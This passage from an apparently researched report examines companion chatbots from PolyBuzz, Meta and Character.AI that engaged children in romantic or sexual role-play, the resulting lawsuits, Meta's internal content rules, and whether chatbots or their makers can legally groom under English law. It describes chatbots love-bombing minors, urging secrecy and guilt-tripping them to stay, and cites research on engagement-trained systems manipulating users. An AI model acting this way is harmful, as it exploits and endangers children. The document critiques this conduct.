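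The newest suit concerns PolyBuzz, one of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested. In the first week of December 2026, a California mother, Nadeze Connelly, sued its maker, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, and Google. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm, to Sexual AI Chat App* (Barmann, 2026) reports her allegation that YouTube showed her nine-year-old daughter an advertisement for the app, although the girl's account belonged to a child under 13. Connelly also alleges that the girl could download the app from Google's store, which rated it for users aged 17 and over. According to Connelly, the girl indicated early in the chat that she was under 13, and the chatbot, posing as a classmate, called her a sexual name and described having sex with her. Connelly says the girl is now in therapy.

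The classmate persona fits the comparison with grooming poorly, since a classmate is not an adult. The alleged speed of the sexual talk also makes it look more like solicitation. Connelly calls what happened "abuse". Her lawyer says that Google "lured" the girl through a targeted advertisement, knowing she was a minor. The suit therefore blames Google's advertising, which reached her before the chatbot wrote anything, for the part of the story that most resembles a groomer choosing a victim and gaining access.

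Connelly's claims are negligence, product liability, emotional distress and breach of California's chatbot law. Neither company had commented by 4 December. PolyBuzz has a teen mode that blocks unsuitable conversations and stays on once someone activates it, but it offers little protection to a child who never turns it on.

### Meta's chatbots and Meta's rules

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so its chatbots sit inside apps that teenagers already use. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children*, which reported on several months of tests. Across hundreds of conversations, both Meta's own assistant and characters written by users took part in sexual role-play, including with users who had said they were minors. In one test, a chatbot speaking in a celebrity's licensed voice role-played a graphic sexual scene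 with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. In another, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer caught the character with a 17-year-old fan, and the chatbot described the character's arrest. It played the part even though the model had evidently learned that such conduct is a crime.

Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its chatbots gave to users under 18 over a month. If accurate, that is one response in 5,000. These responses were surely not spread evenly, and the figure is compatible with nearly all teenagers seeing none and a small number having long sexual conversations. After the tests, Meta removed access to sexual role-play with its main assistant for accounts registered to minors and cut back explicit conversations in celebrity voices.

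The evidence so far resembles what ParentsTogether Action found on Character.AI. But *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, published by Reuters in August 2025, described an internal Meta document that no transcript could have revealed. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness.

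The document did bar chatbots from describing sexual acts in role-play with a child, and from describing a child under 13 in terms indicating that the child was sexually desirable. It also said that the standards did not necessarily represent ideal or even preferable output. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

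Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also conceded that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

A written rule that permits romance with a child shows that somebody considered the case and decided to allow it. In a civil suit, this would be strong evidence that the company foresaw the conduct. When a filter misses a sexual message, by contrast, the company can say that it tried to stop such messages and fell short, and the dispute is then about whether it tried hard enough. Garcia had no comparable rule to cite, and her complaint based its argument about the defendants' knowledge mainly on Google's internal warnings and the founders' public remarks.

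Stone's explanation is possible, since people approve long documents without reading every example. But it is hard to reconcile with the list of approvers, and a plaintiff would ask each of them what they had read.

The permission also doesn't show how often a chatbot acted on it or whether any child was harmed, and it gives no sign that anyone at Meta wanted children abused. An obvious alternative is that the staff wanted engaging chatbots and set the limit at explicit sex. That is a strange limit from a child-protection point of view, because a chatbot could have followed the document exactly and still taken a child through most of O'Connell's stages.

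Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They argued that conduct that would be unlawful if a human did it is not excusable just because a machine does it. Criminal law may or may not support this argument.

### What has changed for under-18s

Character.AI introduced parental controls and other features for teenagers after the first suits, then stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Minors could still use some other parts of the platform, such as guided interactive stories. Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. The suspension left teenagers with access to Meta's general assistant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace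 for Impending Wave of State Regulation* says both companies banned minors from their chatbots, which is too broad for Meta.

These changes go well beyond better filters, but they are voluntary and depend on the companies knowing which users are children. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general objected that Character.AI's restrictions were incomplete and that a future owner could reverse them.

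Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and a new owner is now likely. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) presents the families' lawsuits as background to the filing, though the company didn't say how much of its trouble came from them.

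The auction put users' conversations up for sale. Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the chats included those of children "pulled into sexual conversations". *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to stop the auction and said that characters had drawn both children and adults into explicit exchanges. ParentsTogether Action's test had no adult accounts for comparison. If the attorneys general are right about adults, the chatbots were probably not singling out children.

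*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. The company says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users and is committed to its safety standards. The account of a child who registered with an adult's date of birth could still transfer, unless the company has identified the child some other way. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

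## Whether a chatbot or its maker can groom

The lawsuits against Character.AI ended without a court deciding who had groomed the children, or whether anybody had. It could have been the chatbot, the user who wrote its persona or the company that runs it. The answer depends mostly on whether grooming requires a purpose and, if so, what kind is enough.

### A chatbot without a sexual purpose

The simplest position is that a chatbot cannot groom. Grooming prepares a child for sexual abuse, so somebody has to want the abuse, and a language model has no sexual desire. It can write that an art teacher is in love with his pupil, but a novelist can write the same thing without sharing the teacher's desire. Someone who holds this view can still think that such a conversation with a chatbot seriously harms a child, but they would describe the chatbot as a dangerous product.

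Other people have to infer a groomer's sexual motive from behaviour, and Winters and colleagues allow that even the groomer may not recognise it until shortly before the abuse. The inference is reasonable because an adult who secretly courts a child very probably has a sexual interest in the child. The same messages from a chatbot are much weaker evidence of a motive, because a model that has learned from romance fiction could write them without wanting anything. This difference seems a good enough reason to infer a sexual motive in the adult but not in the companion chatbots tested so far.

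### Manipulation without intent

A child who falls in love with a chatbot, hides the relationship and ends up in a sexual scene may suffer much the same harm whether or not the chatbot had a purpose. This is the main reason to judge grooming by conduct and effect rather than purpose. AI researchers have already defined manipulation without requiring a purpose.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind, or threatened them with a penalty for not complying. The system doesn't need to intend any of this. A response benefits the system if it helps the system towards the objective its designers trained it on, a condition meant to exclude accidents. The paper's examples include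 charming someone with praise and threatening to withdraw from the conversation, tactics that child-protection workers would recognise.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since a story that plays on a reader's emotions can meet it. They would rather know about every case, even harmless ones. A definition this broad is reasonable for safety research but is a poor basis for an accusation of child abuse.

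Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reintroduce a limited kind of intent. They say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training, and has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition of intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by chance. They stress that having intent in this sense implies nothing about a chatbot's mind or moral status, and that designers are still responsible for safety.

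Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to prolong conversations, so that it is rewarded for making a child feel guilty about leaving. A reply that does this is manipulative by Kenton's definition if the guilt keeps the child there, and a chatbot that plans such replies has intent in Carroll's sense. If the chatbot instead picked up the same reply from romance fiction, it is no longer clear that the chatbot benefits. Carroll and colleagues criticise Kenton's approach because a model can copy manipulation from its training data, and examining the model's objective would not reveal it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a real companion chatbot learned such replies from rewards or copied them from its training data.

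One possible test of whether a chatbot is planning is to change what its actions can achieve and see whether it adapts. The artist character on Character.AI asked to move to a "private chat" when the conversation was already private, so the request looked more like copying than planning, but this is only one exchange.

Even a reliable test for manipulation would not settle whether a chatbot can groom, because grooming seems to require a purpose in a way that manipulation does not. Guilt-tripping a child is objectionable whatever its purpose, but most of what a groomer does early on is objectionable only because of its purpose. If purpose is ignored, a groomer's first month with a lonely pupil looks the same as a kind teacher's. Defining grooming by its outcome, so that affection counts only if it leads to sexual talk, would work for sorting transcripts. But it would exclude an offender whom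 the police stop before anything sexual happens, and section 15 exists largely to catch that offender. The term "sexual manipulation of a child" would describe the worst transcripts without requiring a purpose.

A chatbot might have something close to the purpose that grooming requires in one case. If training rewarded sexual conversations with children, and the model learned that affection led to them, it would be affectionate because of the sexual conversations that followed. The published tests don't show this about any companion chatbot.

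### The company's purpose

A company can have purposes even if its software has none. The company chooses the model, filters and training, and profits when users become attached. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, attributes unwanted sexual messages from companions to deliberate design intended to keep users engaged.

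A company that uses romance to keep a child on its app is hard to describe as grooming the child, because its purpose is engagement. A groomer uses affection to get sex, whereas for the company sexual talk is at most a means of getting attention or money. Meta's internal rules permitted romantic conversations with children, but that does not show that Meta aimed to bring them about.

A profit motive doesn't clear a company, though. Somebody who prepares a child for abuse by paying customers is grooming, even if they only care about the money. By the same reasoning, a company that deliberately let its chatbots have sexual conversations with children because those children then subscribed would be close to a groomer. American federal law on enticement doesn't require the persuader's own gratification either. A company that would have preferred to avoid such conversations but spent too little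 on preventing them is better described as indifferent. McGlynn and colleagues studied published policies and outside reports rather than internal records. These sources are good evidence of missing safeguards but weaker evidence of what anyone at a company intended.

Personas complicate the question further, because the company may never have seen the character a child talks to. McGlynn and colleagues divide responsibility between the user who wrote the character, the user who talks to it and the platform whose model produces its replies. British regulation makes a similar division. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, the regulator Ofcom treats the output of characters that users create and share as user-generated content. The platform still has duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people from such content when it is illegal. But if a user wrote the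 character of a seductive teacher, it is harder to argue that the character expresses the company's own purpose.

### Making a child easier to groom

Australia's eSafety Commissioner warns that prolonged, highly sexualised conversations with a companion chatbot can weaken a child's sense of what is appropriate, particularly with unknown adults. This can make it easier for predators to groom and abuse the child, online or in person. On this view, a chatbot can help prepare a child for grooming even if nobody intends it to.

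The mechanism is plausible, since human offenders use sexual talk to desensitise children. But eSafety cites no study for the warning, and related research is scarce. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of these concerned Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. A convincing study would need to follow children over several years and account for loneliness, which could lead the same child to both a companion chatbot and a groomer.

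If the warning is correct, sexual chatbots are a risk factor for grooming. Poor supervision is also a risk factor, but people don't say that an inattentive parent has groomed a child. An offender would be grooming, however, if they sent a child to a sexual chatbot to prepare the child for abuse, much as some offenders show children pornography.

### Chatbot-driven abuse

McGlynn and colleagues sort abuse involving chatbots by what the chatbot contributes.

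| Type | The chatbot's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse, without particular prompting from the user | Sending a user unwanted sexual messages |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps a user to abuse someone else | Advising an offender on how to groom a child |
| Chatbot-simulated | Acts out an abusive scene that the user began | Role-playing incest |
| Chatbot-normalising | Makes abuse seem acceptable | Agreeing with a misogynistic remark |

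They class "grooming behaviours", along with coercion and control, as chatbot-driven. Their examples are love-bombing (overwhelming someone with affection early on), encouraging isolation from family and friends, and making it hard to leave a conversation. They write that such behaviour is "similar to patterns of grooming" when a chatbot directs it at children. This cautious wording is sensible because they have just defined grooming as something an adult does to make sexual abuse possible, and none of these examples is necessarily sexual. They go slightly further on reports of Meta's chatbots initiating intimate conversations with children, which they say can be seen as grooming behaviours.

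McGlynn and colleagues chose the word "driven" because it describes what a chatbot does without assigning responsibility, but they repeatedly call the chatbot the "perpetrator", which implies that it is responsible. The "driven" type also doesn't quite fit the conversation between Olivia, the invented 12-year-old, and her art teacher, because Olivia took several of the steps herself. The conversation falls somewhere between driven and simulated abuse, and McGlynn and colleagues accept that their types overlap. For child protection, it shouldn't matter much whether Olivia or the teacher took each step, since a child's enthusiasm doesn't excuse an adult.

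### The gap in English criminal law

McGlynn and colleagues describe the law as it stood on 9 March 2026. If a man asks a chatbot how to groom a child and then does it, he is the principal offender, and the chatbot's provider could conceivably be an accessory for helping him. When the chatbot itself makes the advances, there is no human offender to help, so the provider could be guilty only as the principal.

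English offences that apply to "a person" normally apply to companies too. But most child sexual offences, including the section 15A offence of sexual communication with a child, apply only to "a person aged 18 or over". McGlynn and colleagues read this as an implicit exemption for companies. The chatbot itself cannot commit these offences because it is not a legal person.

Another obstacle is mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most serious crimes require. McGlynn and colleagues argue that asking what a chatbot intended or knew is at odds with how it works. This also prevents courts from holding the provider responsible in the way an employer can be held responsible for an employee's crime, because the chatbot would first have to commit a crime with the required state of mind.

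Prosecutors could look for the guilty mind inside the company instead. Under the traditional rule, they had to find an individual who had committed the offence and was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". That was hard in a large company, where one team may train the model, another set the filters and a third approve the rules.

Parliament has since relaxed that rule. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the company's activities, which could well include the head of a chatbot division. The change may also satisfy the age requirement, because the manager is an adult. But the manager must still commit the offence, and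 a manager who only wanted subscriptions would lack the purpose section 15A requires. The section 250 rule also excludes some conduct that takes place entirely abroad, where many chatbot companies make their decisions.

### A proposed offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues want a new crime that avoids the question of what a chatbot intends. A person or company would commit it by creating, supplying or otherwise making available a chatbot with a substantial risk of generating any of the following:

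- content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user
- certain harmful images, such as sexual deepfakes and indecent images of children
- simulated non-consensual sexual activity, or simulated sexual activity with a child under 13
- content that helps or encourages a user to commit one of the priority offences listed in the Online Safety Act

The maximum sentence would be five years. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind, and the company would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk. A court could consider the company's testing before release, its age checks and how it fixed problems afterwards. The proposal borrows from the offence of dangerous driving, which punishes people for endangering others, and from the Bribery Act 2010, which punishes companies that fail to prevent bribery.

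The draft offence fits the evidence about companion chatbots much better than a grooming offence does, because it targets carelessness. McGlynn and colleagues explain that a company would only need to produce enough evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence. But the draft requires the company "to prove" the defence, which is normally a heavier burden. The draft also leaves unclear whether writing a persona on somebody else's platform counts as creating a chatbot. If it does, a teenager who publishes a flirtatious teacher persona could be committing a serious crime.

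The age limit of 13 matters too. A simulated sexual scene with Olivia would be covered, but if the child were 14, or if the romance never became sexual, prosecutors would probably have to show a substantial risk of serious harm. They would need better evidence of how these conversations affect children than anyone has published.

### What lawmakers have done since

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed chatbot offences during the passage of the Crime and Policing Act. She said in the debate of 18 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so a family has "no perpetrator to pursue". The Lords approved her amendments that day.

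RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the amendments would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. For users under 18, the list of prohibited content was longer and included pornography and encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. The summary does not mention romance or grooming. However, Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendments, said in a speech carried by Parallel Parliament that they would also outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable.

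The government preferred regulation. On 16 April Kidron told the Lords that chatbots were "grooming and coercing children", according to Parallel Parliament. The minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the government shared her aim and disagreed only about what would be effective and enforceable. The Lords then voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. The Act became law in April without them, although RPC's summary still treated them as pending in June.

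According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), the Act's new offences covering AI generators of child sexual abuse material apply to both individuals and companies. These offences are unlikely to cover companion chatbots. In Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Debates between Baroness Kidron and Lord Hanson of Flint*, Kidron complains that the government narrowed the clauses to files made deliberately and exclusively for creating such material.

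For chatbots generally, section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation. They must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. The power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for priority offences. The problem of purpose arises again here, because it isn't clear that a chatbot's sexual message to a child would be illegal under section 15A. Ministers could settle this, since they can also rewrite the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots.

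A second law from April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, may be more useful. It lets ministers require online services to keep children under a specified age from using a service or some of its features, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). Ministers could presumably use this power to keep children from romantic role-play with chatbots without first deciding whether the role-play was a crime.

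In the United States, McGlynn and colleagues point to laws in Utah and California that let people sue an AI provider that breaks its duties and harms them. Parents can sue on behalf of a child. Criminal law has gone furthest in a case unrelated to grooming. RPC reports that Florida prosecutors are investigating whether OpenAI is criminally liable for information that ChatGPT gave to a gunman before a mass shooting. The state's attorney general said that a person in the chatbot's position would face a murder charge. That case differs from a romance between a chatbot and a child because it involves a human killer whom the company might have helped.

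### One conversation and three possible groomers

Suppose Olivia had been a real 12-year-old in England, her conversation with the art teacher had otherwise been the same, and another user had written the teacher character.

| | The model | The persona's author | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Writes the invitation, the requests for secrecy and the declaration of love | Writes the character, but none of the messages | Runs the model and sends emails asking her to return |
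| Perpetrator | Not a legal person | A person, though perhaps under 18 | A legal person, but apparently outside the child sexual offences |
| Purpose | No sexual purpose | Unknown, perhaps entertainment | Engagement and revenue, as far as anyone has shown |
| Victim | A child who has stated her age | No particular child | A child whose account says she is 13 and whose messages say she is 12 |

The model's conduct comes closest to grooming, but the model meets almost none of the other elements. The author is the only one of the three who could have a sexual interest in children. But an author who never speaks to Olivia or sees her messages gains no access to her, and may have written the teacher character for adults. The company knows the most about her age and has the most power to stop the conversation. Its failure to do so looks like negligence, or the indifference that McGlynn and colleagues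 want to punish.

The three together don't make a groomer in English law. Even under section 250, one senior manager would have to commit the whole offence, which could happen in a very small company. If a man ran a companion app alone, wrote the teacher himself, aimed it at children and read their replies for sexual gratification, prosecutors would have a much stronger case under section 15A. They would still have to persuade a court that he was communicating with Olivia when his software chose the words.
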